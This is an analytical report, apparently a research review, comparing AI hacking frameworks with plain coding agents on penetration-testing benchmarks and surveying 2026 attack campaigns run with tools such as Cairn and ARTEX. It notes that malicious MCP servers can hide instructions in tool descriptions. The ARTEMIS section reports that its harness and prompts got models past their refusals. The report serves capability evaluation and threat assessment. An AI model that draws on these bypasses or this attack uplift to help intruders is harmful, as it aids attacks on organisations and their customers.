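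A server that only accepts local connections avoids much of this danger, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that it still runs with the user's permissions. The server might also be malicious. It can hide instructions in its tool descriptions, which enter the model's context before the model calls any tool. *PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) describes an email server called postmark-mcp, which was harmless until an update made it secretly send copies of all outgoing mail to somebody else. Evaluators who test an unreleased model with downloaded hacking tools should run the tools in an isolated environment with no valuable passwords or files.

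### A tool server or a plain shell?

A model can run the same security programs, such as scanners, through a tool server or through a shell on a computer where they are installed. With a tool server, the model chooses from a list of functions, whereas in a shell it writes its own commands.

The server's clearest potential advantage is that it can build valid commands. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto et al., 2026) tested how well open-weight models turn 5,000 plain-language requests into commands for 1,642 tools in Kali Linux. When the models saw only the request, none got more than 42% of the commands exactly right. The arguments were the main difficulty. Even with the official documentation, the strong model that helped create the benchmark invented or misspelt options in over half of its first commands. A typed function could prevent many such mistakes by offering only options that exist.

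The 42% probably understates what these models could do in a shell. Li and colleagues required an exact match with a reference command, so a different command that did the same job counted as wrong. The models also couldn't run a command, see an error and try again, as an agent would. The test also left out the leading commercial models.

A server can also shorten and structure a program's output, and it gives tools to a model whose host has no shell. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) says that a server exposes only the operations its developer has declared and can keep a better record of who did what. These limits and records help a penetration tester who has to stay within an agreed scope, but they are much less useful to an attacker. HexStrike loses most of this control because it includes a function that runs any command.

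The main drawback of a tool server is that its function descriptions take up space in the model's context. If each description and schema took 150 tokens, HexStrike's 150 functions would use 22,500 tokens before the model started work. That is a small share of a leading model's context window but could fill much of the window of a small model on a laptop. Li and colleagues consider it impractical to list hundreds of security tools this way. A model also has to learn each function from its description, whereas its training data included millions of shell commands.

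Separate functions also give the model less freedom than a shell. In a shell, the model can run a scan, filter the results and pass them to a script it has just written in one step. With separate functions, it may need three calls and have to read all the output in between. It also can't use any option that a function leaves out.

A brief search found no controlled comparison of the two on hacking tasks. The closest experiment is on office work. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks with typed tools, a shell or both. TheAgentCompany tasks simulate jobs at a software company, and APEX-Agents tasks cover banking, consulting and law. The scores below are percentages and include partial credit.

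| Tasks | Model | Typed tools only | Shell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| APEX-Agents | Opus 4.8 | 41.1 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 45.5 |

The shell beat the typed tools in all four comparisons and used 19–72% fewer tokens. Adding typed tools to the shell did not detectably change the scores. The shell may have done better partly because the models could combine several operations into one command. On TheAgentCompany, 94% of calls with only the shell used features for combining or structuring commands, and the typical call contained four. With only typed tools, 16% of calls on that benchmark exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 0.3% in the shell.

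Mak and colleagues also let the models write small programs that could call the typed tools but do nothing else. The models used fewer tokens this way than when they called the tools one at a time, but they still scored lower than they did with the shell. Being able to write code therefore doesn't seem to make up for a restricted set of actions.

I expect this to carry over to hacking for strong models, since most security tools already run from the command line. But it may not, because security programs have more obscure options than everyday text utilities. Some need a connection to stay open for a long time, which a well-designed server could manage for the model. Mak and colleagues also wrote the 60 typed tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, and a better set might have scored higher.

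Weaker models may benefit more from typed tools. In a coding experiment, *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared a shell with a set of small, separate tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 needed more steps and more input tokens with the separate tools, while the much smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B became more efficient, apparently because it made fewer basic errors. Citing a review by Happe and Cito, Patel and Almaiah make a similar claim about hacking. They say that small models can often describe an attack correctly but fail to carry it out, and that typed tools recover much of the lost performance, though they give no figures for the recovery.

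An evaluator with limited time should probably start a strong model in a plain shell and try a weak one with both a plain shell and a tool server. The published result should state whether the model had a shell. *MCPWorld* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a shell, keeping its other tools the same, and warns that shell access can distort comparisons between benchmarks.

### PentestChain and weak models

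PentestChain goes further than typed tools by running most of the attack without a model. Patel and Almaiah designed it for organisations that can't afford to keep running a leading commercial model. It works through ten fixed phases, from finding machines on a network to writing a report. Its central component is an "exploit map", a table of 41 entries that link particular services, often down to the exact version, to known exploits. If a scan finds a service in the table, the software selects the exploit without using a model. It prompts a model for a suggestion only when nothing matches, and checks the suggestion before using it.

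PentestChain gives the model nine limited jobs, such as ranking known vulnerabilities, choosing options for a web scan and suggesting fixes. It first tries Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model on the user's own computer, and then the free tiers of two cloud services. If none of them gives a usable answer, it uses a fixed rule. An MCP server exposes the whole system through 11 tools. A model connected to PentestChain can therefore trigger most of the attack sequence with very few calls, whereas one connected to HexStrike has to assemble an attack from 150 functions.

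Patel and Almaiah ran PentestChain ten times across five targets and paid nothing to use the models. It did best on Metasploitable 2, a practice machine full of old vulnerabilities, where it broke in through several services and took about 22 minutes per run. On Windows 7, it found two working exploits in one run and none in the other. It didn't break into a modern Debian server or a web application in a container. It identified seven known vulnerabilities on the Debian server, but the exploit map had no match for any of them.

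They also count a web-focused Linux machine as a success, with an average of three confirmed exploits. This is doubtful because one of the three exploits they list for one run targets a Windows flaw. The count may be of exploits that the map selected rather than actual break-ins.

Their conclusion that PentestChain is about as effective as frameworks with premium models goes beyond their evidence. They haven't run the planned comparison with PentestGPT, the standard benchmarks or the test that removes the exploit map, all of which they label "projected". They expect a 7B model would rarely exploit anything without the map. Metasploitable 2 was also their target during development, which gave the map an advantage there.

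PentestChain still shows why a weak model's score in a plain shell can be misleading. If a small model breaks into 1 of 20 practice machines from a shell, but into 9 when it runs inside free software with a good exploit map, its public baseline is at least 9 out of 20. An evaluator who reports only the shell result misses most of what somebody could do with the model.

If a model breaks into 9 machines using this software, but the software breaks into 8 without a model, the model has added only 1. Keeping the model away from attackers would barely reduce the danger, because they could still download the software. The software can also hide differences between models. A much better model might break into 10 machines, and an evaluator who compared only the totals could conclude that it was hardly more capable.

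Evaluators who use software with this much built-in attack knowledge should therefore also run it with the model switched off. This should be fairly easy with PentestChain, because it already has a fixed rule that can replace the model in each of its nine jobs.

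## How much do these frameworks add over a general coding agent?

To find out how much a framework adds, a tester has to run the same model with and without it. Published scores rarely allow this comparison, because people often test a new framework on a newer model than the one used with older frameworks. Some of the improvement then comes from the model, and readers can't tell how much from the score alone.

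### MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 against plain Codex

Dhakal and colleagues ran their plain agents on the 104 XBOW web tasks to supply this missing control. They define the "architecture residual" as

$$\Delta = P - C$$

where *P* is the framework's published score and *C* is the plain agent's average score per pass with the same model. They treat a residual of up to 5 percentage points as no practical difference, 5 to 15 as a sign that the framework may help, and more than 15 as a substantial advantage.

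For *C* they used Codex, the strongest of their three plain agents. They compared it with PentestGPT V2 and with MAPTA, a 2025 web-hacking framework with separate roles for coordinating the work, carrying it out and checking that an attack succeeded. The table shows the share of XBOW tasks solved.

| Model | Released | Plain Codex, average of two passes | Plain Codex, solved in either pass | Framework |
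|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 67.3% | 77.9% | MAPTA, 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 79.8% | 88.5% | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 92.3% | 95.2% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | — | — | PentestGPT V2, 91% |

The remaining difference is 9.6 points for MAPTA and 5.2 for PentestGPT V2. MAPTA was also slightly cheaper, at $0.206 per task compared with $0.266 for Codex. Codex's failed tasks cost an average of $0.51 each, compared with $0.15 for those it solved, so MAPTA's lower cost fits the idea that a good planner wastes less effort on dead ends.

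The 85% reported for PentestGPT V2 is probably too high. Deng and colleagues describe it in their text as the best of three runs and give the mean as 83%, although the caption of their results table labels all the figures as means. The gap between PentestGPT V2's mean and Codex's is about 3 points, which Dhakal and colleagues would count as no practical difference. PentestGPT V2 also used GPT-5.2's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Without it, the framework scored 76%, below Codex's average, so a difference in reasoning settings could create or remove the whole gap.

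The comparison's main limitation is that Dhakal and colleagues didn't run either framework themselves. They took the scores from the developers' papers, whose tests used different budgets and copies of the tasks. About 40 of the 104 targets needed repairs before they would run, so the copies can't have been identical. Luck could also account for part of MAPTA's 10-task lead. The plain agent Pi solved 58 tasks on one pass and 46 on the next, although nothing had changed between them. XBOW is also public, so the models may have learned about the tasks in training. The testers planted a new random string in each target, which stops a model from repeating a memorised answer but not from remembering how to reach it.

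### Older frameworks scored below plain agents

Most frameworks that Deng and colleagues tested did worse than the plain agents. They ran five older frameworks, including the original PentestGPT, on the same XBOW tasks with GPT-5. Even in its best of three runs, each solved only 40–49% of the tasks, while the same model averaged 67% in Codex, 53% in OpenCode and 50% in Pi. With GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, four of the older frameworks scored 50–61%, while Codex averaged 80%.

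Broken targets can't explain much of this, because PentestGPT V2 solved up to 91% of the tasks in the same laboratory. Differences in spending might explain more. The older frameworks may also hold newer models back, since much of their design makes up for weaknesses that those models no longer have. The differences between frameworks have narrowed too. With GPT-4o (May 2024), the five frameworks solved 27% to 39% of the tasks, so the best solved 44% more than the worst. With GPT-5, the best solved 22.5% more. The absolute gap shrank much less, from 12 percentage points to 9.

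To measure what each part of PentestGPT V2 contributes, Deng and colleagues started with GPT-5.2 in a bare shell with simple instructions and added the parts one at a time:

| Configuration | XBOW tasks | Practice machines (of 13) | Hosts in a Windows network (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With typed tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With the difficulty-based planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
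| With external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

PentestGPT V2 scored 31 points higher than the bare shell on XBOW, but only 3 to 5 points higher than Codex. Codex scored about 26 points higher than the bare shell with the same model, although neither contains anything made for hacking. An evaluator who uses a minimal loop around a shell as the baseline could therefore badly underestimate the model, and would overestimate how much hacking frameworks add.

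### What a second attempt is worth

Two passes of plain Codex with GPT-5 solved 81 different tasks, one more than MAPTA. With GPT-5.2, two passes solved 92, or 88.5%, which is above PentestGPT V2's best run. The two Codex passes cost about $55 in total, compared with $21 for MAPTA's run, so someone willing to pay the difference can solve about as many tasks without a hacking framework. These results don't show that Codex is the better harness, because it cost more and MAPTA might also have solved new tasks on a second pass.

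How much a second pass helps depends on how the difficulty varies between tasks. If all 104 tasks were equally hard for GPT-5 and the attempts were independent, each task would have a 67.3% chance of being solved per pass, and two passes would solve

$$104 \times \left(1 - (1 - 0.673)^2\right) \approx 93$$

tasks. Codex solved 81. It also solved 59 tasks on both passes, whereas the formula predicts 47, and it failed 23 tasks twice, whereas the formula predicts 11. The tasks clearly weren't equally hard.

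A simple mixture fits the results better. Suppose GPT-5 always solves 48 of the tasks, never solves 12 and has an even chance on the other 44. One pass then solves 48 + 22 = 70 tasks on average. A second pass adds half of the 22 tasks that the first one missed by chance, bringing the total to 81. A third would add five or six more, and no number of passes would get beyond 92. Other mixtures would fit two passes just as well, so these exact numbers are only illustrative.

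Codex solved 11 tasks on its second pass that it had failed on its first, so a single failure doesn't show that a task is beyond the model. Even two passes are too few to estimate the odds of solving any one task. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) is better suited to this because it ran each of four models 100 times against one unchanging target.

### Security prompts and newer models

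Frameworks also add instructions written by people who know hacking. To test whether such instructions help by themselves, Dhakal and colleagues gave Codex with GPT-5 either a detailed security prompt for each task or a security prompt covering the whole system.

| Prompt | First pass | Second pass | Solved in either pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's default | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
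| Detailed task prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 |
| Whole-system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 |

Both security prompts lowered the score and raised the cost by 16–18%. The harm from the whole-system prompt is uncertain, because its second pass came within 2 tasks of the default. The detailed prompt did worse both times. It may have pushed the model to follow a fixed routine instead of the evidence, but the experiment can't confirm this, and other prompts might do better. Evaluators who write their own instructions should at least run the agent's default prompt as well.

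A better model made far more difference than any framework or prompt. Plain Codex scored 67.3% with GPT-5 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had a higher spending limit ($5 per task instead of $0.75), but this explains only part of the 25-point gain, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each, more than GPT-5 solved in two passes. GPT-5.5 also used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.2.

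Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 scored higher than PentestGPT V2 with Claude Opus 4.5. Since the models differ, the comparison is weak evidence about the two harnesses. But XBOW is becoming useless for measuring what frameworks add, because a framework can add at most 8 solved tasks when the model already solves 96 of 104 in a plain agent.

### ARTEMIS on a live university network

XBOW tasks usually take only one to three steps, according to Deng and colleagues, so a planner and a long memory are of little use. Their results on GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines, suggest that frameworks may matter more in longer attacks, since an intruder on GOAD has to chain five to ten steps across several machines. Typed tools alone made no difference, but the planner and memory together raised the number of hosts compromised from 2 to 4. A full run cost about $28.50 and took around three hours.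 However, the comparison is again with the bare shell, which did much worse than Codex on XBOW, so Codex might have compromised more than 2 hosts.

PentestGPT V2, running on Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025), also solved 10 of 13 new machines in a public HackTheBox season in 2025 and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. The solutions weren't public during the season, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. This test didn't include a plain agent for comparison either.

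*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on long attacks. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. All participants started from the same kind of virtual machine. The professionals received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours of active work. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity, but participants lost some of the difficulty points if they confirmed a weakness without exploiting it.

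The team also built its own framework, ARTEMIS (not to be confused with ARTEX). A supervisor keeps a task list and notes, starts any number of sub-agents, each with instructions written for its job, and passes their findings to a module that checks whether they are real. When the context fills up, ARTEMIS summarises its progress and continues in a new session. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other combined several supervisor models with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, all from the first half of 2025.

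| Harness | Model | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | — | 0 |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 0 | — | 0 |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | 0 | — | 0 |

The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4, so the mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall. The rows with GPT-5 are the relevant ones for judging the framework's value. In those rows, ARTEMIS scored 1.4 times as high as Codex and 2.7 times as high as CyAgent, a simple agent from earlier research. ARTEMIS had roughly 6 valid findings and Codex had 4, but most of the difference in points came from the difficulty of what ARTEMIS found.

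ARTEMIS also had far more time. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS worked for 16 hours, of which Lin and colleagues counted the first ten. An attacker using Codex could have restarted it, perhaps 30 times in ten hours. On XBOW, one restart led to 11 more solved tasks. The experiment shows that ARTEMIS can keep a model working for a long time without supervision, but not how much of its lead would remain if Codex ran for as long. The GPT-5 version cost $291 for all 16 hours, or about $18 an hour.

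Claude Code and MAPTA scored zero in the table because they refused the task, and Incalmo, whose plan follows a rigid graph, scored zero because it got stuck in early reconnaissance. These zeros have little to do with hacking skill. ARTEMIS had no refusals even though it used some of the same models, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the harness and its prompts were directly responsible for getting past the refusals. A framework can thus greatly increase what an attacker gets from a model without improving the model's reasoning. An evaluator who tested GPT-5 only in MAPTA would have recorded no ability on this network, although MAPTA was the best harness for the same model on XBOW.

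ARTEMIS's advantage almost disappeared on short tasks. With GPT-5 it solved 48.6% of the Cybench CTFs, and CyAgent solved 45.9%. These percentages fit 18 and 17 solved tasks out of 37, and Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to chance. They expected ARTEMIS to help organise long work in a complicated network, not to give the model new knowledge.

They left out PentestGPT and CAI because they considered both semi-autonomous and wanted to test agents that work without a person. This was reasonable for the versions they had in mind, but it means the best field trial so far omits the two best-known free frameworks. ARTEMIS is free, so it counts towards the public baseline. The study also covered only one network and had too few participants for statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

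### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It seems that it could carry out the attacks but hadn't noticed the opportunities. Two other studies measure these abilities separately by testing the stages of an attack one at a time.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides web attacks into stages, with a correct answer written by experts for each, and has 346 tasks across 12 scenarios. At every stage, the model receives the correct result of the previous stage, so an early mistake can't lower its later scores. The nine models tested date from 2023 to August 2025.

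| Stage | Average score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | 0.29 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Filtering out those that don't apply | 0.55 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Deciding what to attack next | 0.25 | Agreement with the experts' ranking |
| Writing an exploit | 0.26 | Share that achieved the intended effect |
| Repairing a faulty exploit | 0.60 | Share that ran without syntax errors after repair |

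The 0.25 for decisions measures average agreement with experts, not a success rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.26 for exploits. Models tended to judge each weakness separately and overlook that one attack had to come before another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) was best at gathering and filtering weaknesses but tied with GPT-3.5 for the fewest working exploits. In the decision stage, a better prompting strategy doubled average agreement from 0.25 to 0.50. This contrasts with the XBOW result for security prompts, perhaps because older models, answering one question at a time, needed more guidance than GPT-5 does in Codex.

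Yang and colleagues then ran complete attacks with GPT-4o. PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of runs when experts carried out its suggestions and in 31% when software did. Two autonomous frameworks, VulnBot and PentestAgent, succeeded in 6% and 3%. A fixed program that called the model once for each stage, in order, reached 31% without any planning by the model. Most of its failures arose before the exploit, since its success rose to 50% when the researchers supplied the correct list of weaknesses, to 53% when they also did the filtering, and to 67% when they also made the decisions.

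These results also show that framework rankings carry over poorly from one task set to another. In Deng and colleagues' tests on XBOW, also with GPT-4o, VulnBot was the best of five frameworks at 39% and the original PentestGPT was the worst at 27%. On Yang and colleagues' scenarios, PentestGPT did several times better than VulnBot, although some of the same researchers worked on both studies. An evaluator who picks one free framework because it leads a published table may well pick the wrong one for other tasks.

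*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI, both of which attackers have used, against 70 web applications with known vulnerabilities. In the reconnaissance phase, the agent had to identify the right vulnerability. If it failed, the researchers told it the answer before the exploitation phase, so that every agent could attempt every exploit. They repeated the test with a knowledge base that included templates for working attacks. Each cell below shows the share of vulnerabilities identified, followed by the share exploited.

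| Framework | Model | Without the knowledge base | With the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| HexStrike AI | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 54% / 61% | 87% / 81% |
| HexStrike AI | GPT-5 | 47% / 54% | 80% / 77% |
| CyberStrikeAI | Gemini 3 Pro | 61% / 56% | 84% / 77% |
| CyberStrikeAI | GPT-5 | 46% / 44% | 87% / 64% |

The knowledge base raised the exploitation rate by 20 to 23 points in every row, while changing the framework or the model shifted it by only 4 to 13 points. A framework's information about particular vulnerabilities may therefore matter more than its planning method, as with the exploit map in PentestChain. The gain would probably be smaller against unfamiliar targets, since all the test targets had publicly known flaws that the knowledge base seems to have covered. Some frameworks also gained more than others. On a subset of 50 targets with Gemini 3 Pro, the knowledge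 base raised HexStrike's exploitation rate from 66% to 90%, but that of NeuroSploit, another free framework, only from 54% to 62%.

In runs without the knowledge base, Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases in which an agent missed a vulnerability but exploited it once it knew what to look for. An ordinary end-to-end test would record all 51 as failures. That is misleading about a common kind of attacker, who already knows of a flaw and is searching for machines that have it. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* cites an older and more extreme example, in which GPT-4 (2023) exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions and 7% without them.

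Yu and colleagues credit HexStrike's high scores to its use of several isolated agents. This explanation is doubtful, because HexStrike is only a tool server. Their description of the set-up doesn't name the host program, and a good host program may account for much of the scores. They also didn't test a plain coding agent. The study is useful for comparing frameworks, but it can't show that HexStrike or CyberStrikeAI adds anything to Codex.

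### The test on 300 servers

In June 2026, news outlets reported that AI agents had broken into up to 69.3% of 300 test servers. The figure comes from *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which used a light, general-purpose agent written by the researchers rather than a well-known hacking framework. The agent had a planning step, a memory that summarised older events, and access through MCP to the common security programs Nmap and WhatWeb (scanners) and Metasploit (an exploitation toolkit). The researchers decided against OpenCode and similar coding agents because these contain elaborate prompts and workflows that might influence the result.

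The servers covered 30 known vulnerabilities, each in ten different settings. Half the servers ran one secure service beside the vulnerable one, and the other half ran three. The agent received only the server's address and worked under limits such as 40 minutes or 40 steps. A server counted as breached if the agent gained control in at least one of three attempts (pass@3).

The 19 models came out between June 2024 and December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 69.3% on the simpler servers and 68.7% on the others, and Claude Opus 4.5 came close behind. The lowest result was 10.7%. With the same harness, models with greater general ability usually did better. The correlation between success and scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.89 for the simpler servers and 0.83 for the others.

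The top score probably understates what the best models could do even at the time. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of the failures to inadequate tools and 42% to the model's misuse of them. Sometimes the toolkit had no exploit for the vulnerability, and the agent apparently had no other way to attack. A coding agent with a full shell might have written its own exploit. The light harness makes models easier to compare, but it isn't suited to finding their public baselines.

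The tools also supplied knowledge that the model lacked. Gemini 3 Pro broke into a server through a vulnerability that became public in April 2025, three months after the model's training data ended. Without web access, it identified the service and found a ready-made exploit in the toolkit. Updating a free tool can therefore give an old model a new ability, even if the loop around the model stays the same.

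### Later models

Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) also reports that in CAIBench, another cybersecurity benchmark, the pairing of model and harness changed performance by a factor of up to 2.6. More recent evidence suggests smaller differences, at least between general harnesses. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether agents can install software on a machine they have entered and keep their access. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from 2026, solved 64 of 203 tasks in a basic test harness and 66 in Claude Code, with three attempts at each task. This comparison covers only one model and one kind of task, and neither harness was made for hacking.

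*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) reused the sub-tasks from the original PentestGPT study and added a newer autonomous harness running Claude. In the autonomous trials, the agent never lost earlier information, so the aids meant to prevent that loss had nothing to fix. If this holds more widely, the memory features of many frameworks may add little for strong models on tasks of that length. ARTEMIS suggests that they could still be useful in work that lasts many hours.

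Plain agents still refuse some tasks. In *CyberPersistBench*, safety policies built into the agents blocked all three attempts on 22 of the 203 tasks in some Codex runs and on 6 in some Claude Code runs. The benchmark's main results exclude those tasks. An attacker could attempt them with a framework that has no such policies, as long as the model itself didn't refuse. An evaluator who excludes them may therefore miss some of what the framework adds.

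GPT-5.2, now a year old, seems to be the newest model with a published matched comparison between a hacking framework and a plain coding agent. ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI appear to have no such comparison with any model.

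## What have attackers done with the free frameworks?

Attackers used free frameworks against well over a thousand websites and organisations during 2026 and broke into at least a hundred. The strength of the evidence for each case depends on its source. Criminals on a forum may exaggerate because they have something to sell. Security companies can describe attacks in detail, but they rarely publish the underlying data, and they also sell the defences. An attacker's own logs are more informative, although an agent can log a success that never happened, and only careless attackers leave their logs where others can read them. Government agencies can collect victim reports that nobody else sees, but their notices sometimes repeat what security companies have published.

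### HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI

The best-known early claim concerns HexStrike AI and rests on the weakest kind of evidence. In late August 2025, Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, a product that companies use to manage traffic and remote access to their networks. Forum users soon claimed that they were using HexStrike to exploit the flaws, and some offered vulnerable machines for sale. Check Point publicised the claims, and SC Media's account of its research relies largely on the posts. (Some later web pages wrongly date the episode to 2026.)

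The posts are fairly good evidence that criminals were interested in HexStrike, but poor evidence that they broke into anything with it. A seller can compile a list of vulnerable machines with an ordinary scanner. Attackers were also exploiting one of the three flaws before Citrix disclosed it, so they didn't need HexStrike for that. Debatty had trouble getting HexStrike to run even routine scans, which adds to the doubt, though he tried it a year later and may have used a different model.

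*Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the vendor Team Cymru, connects the CyberStrikeAI platform with reconnaissance and targeting of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. This doesn't establish that attackers got past the firewalls, and the 21 internet addresses that ran the software in early 2026 show only that people had installed it.

### The Cairn operator who targeted 1,200 online shops

The evidence on Cairn is much better because several attackers left their control panels open to anyone who found them. Snorre began finding these panels around 2 October 2026 and could watch the agents at work. Reuters then independently reviewed the most active attacker's records and identified the victims, which Snorre hadn't named. Claims Journal carried the Reuters story as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

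This attacker, a Chinese speaker, started on 25 September with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By about 16 October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies, including Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins. Snorre estimated that the campaign had used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens.

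Treating each company as one site, the round numbers give

$$\text{success rate} \approx \frac{100}{1{,}200} \approx 8.3\%, \qquad \text{cost per attempt} \approx \frac{\$5{,}000}{1{,}200} \approx \$4.17.$$

Dividing the second figure by the first gives $50 per successful break-in, including the cost of failed attempts. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports NorForge's estimate as about $5 per project. At that rate, the over 1,100 projects Snorre counted would cost about $5,500, close to the total Reuters reports.

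The $50 covers only the tokens, not the servers, the operator's time or the substantial work of preparing the list of targets. According to Snorre's translation of a typical task, the targets were confirmed shopping sites with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and software had already checked that each would accept an order. The attacker had therefore selected sites worth robbing. These may have been better or worse defended than other sites, so the 8.3% shouldn't be read as the chance of breaking into an average company.

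The success rate could also be too low or too high. Some attempts were probably still running when Snorre and Reuters counted. If 300 of the 1,200 were unfinished, the rate among the rest would be 11%. But the count depends heavily on the agents' own records, and most of the victims didn't reply to Reuters. If a quarter of the recorded break-ins were false, the rate would fall to about 6% and the cost per success would rise to $67. Neither correction would make much difference to a criminal's decision to try.

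Reuters couldn't establish how much data, if any, the attacker took from the victims' systems. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site was separate from its other systems and held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website run by a vendor. According to Snorre, the group seems to have wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems so it could make money from them later. A count of break-ins made in October can't show whether the group succeeded.

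A typical successful break-in took around 23 hours. A hundred of them add up to 2,300 hours, and the campaign had lasted about 500, so on average four or five eventual successes must have been running at once, alongside the failures. Luo and colleagues stopped their agents after 40 minutes or 40 steps, and a typical success here took about 35 times that time limit. Part of the 23 hours was probably spent waiting for websites to respond, but a short time limit would still have cut off most of these attacks.

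Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reports that at least three attackers used Cairn. Reuters mentions one who stole a lot of credit card data and another who tried to get the agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

Snorre had started looking for Cairn panels because of an earlier case. The Israeli company Gambit Security had recovered a criminal's server and found three AI harnesses on it, Hermes, Strix and Cairn. Ahmed (2026), in *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records*, adds that the attackers installed skimmers, which copy card details as customers pay, on compromised retail sites. Reuters puts the number of companies at 25 rather than 27. This case is stronger evidence of harm than the 1,200-shop campaign because the attackers stole data. But because the server held three harnesses, it is hard to tell which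 of them carried out the attacks.

### Espionage with Cairn

All the malicious panels that Snorre found seemed to belong to people who wanted money. He saw no obvious sign of government hackers, but pointed out that they presumably know how to secure a control panel. Unit 42 found a probable espionage campaign, which Zorz (2026) describes in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or took data at 10 of them. Seven targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society.

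Unit 42 has moderate confidence that this was intelligence collection linked to China, and believes one person or a small team ran all of it. Individual operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. The operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal.

The results varied a lot in seriousness:

- At a US teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records and to scrambled staff passwords.
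- At an industry standards body, the attackers found dozens of working passwords, overwrote a document in a live ballot, and could take control of meeting and voting functions.
- At a semiconductor company, they guessed a password and used it to create new administrator accounts.
- A registration system connected with a defence-policy programme exposed about 500 user records, some with military or government email addresses.

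Ten out of 19 is 53%, over six times the rate for the online shops, but the two figures aren't really comparable. Unit 42 counted organisations, some of which the attackers tried more than once, and it counted either gaining access or obtaining data as a success. The true rate may also be lower, because 19 is a minimum. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that the researchers couldn't link every operation to a specific target. The spies also did more of their own preparation. One task against a supplier of semiconductor equipment came with the addresses of its remote-access gateways and shared passwords for several sites, which somebody must have collected beforehand.

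### ARTEX

In its alert of 13 November 2026, the most authoritative source on ARTEX, the FBI reported that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. In some cases, they went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours.

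The alert highlights two campaigns. In one, attackers who wanted money stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The other affected customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a data backup service, and opened a way into more than 2,250 separate customer accounts that depend on it, though the FBI doesn't claim that the attackers entered all of them.

Much of this government finding probably relies on the security industry's work. The FBI attaches numbered references to most of these claims, including the three-hour figure and both campaigns, and credits outside researchers for some of its other numbers. The three-hour figure is for the fastest intrusions, and the FBI doesn't give a typical time.

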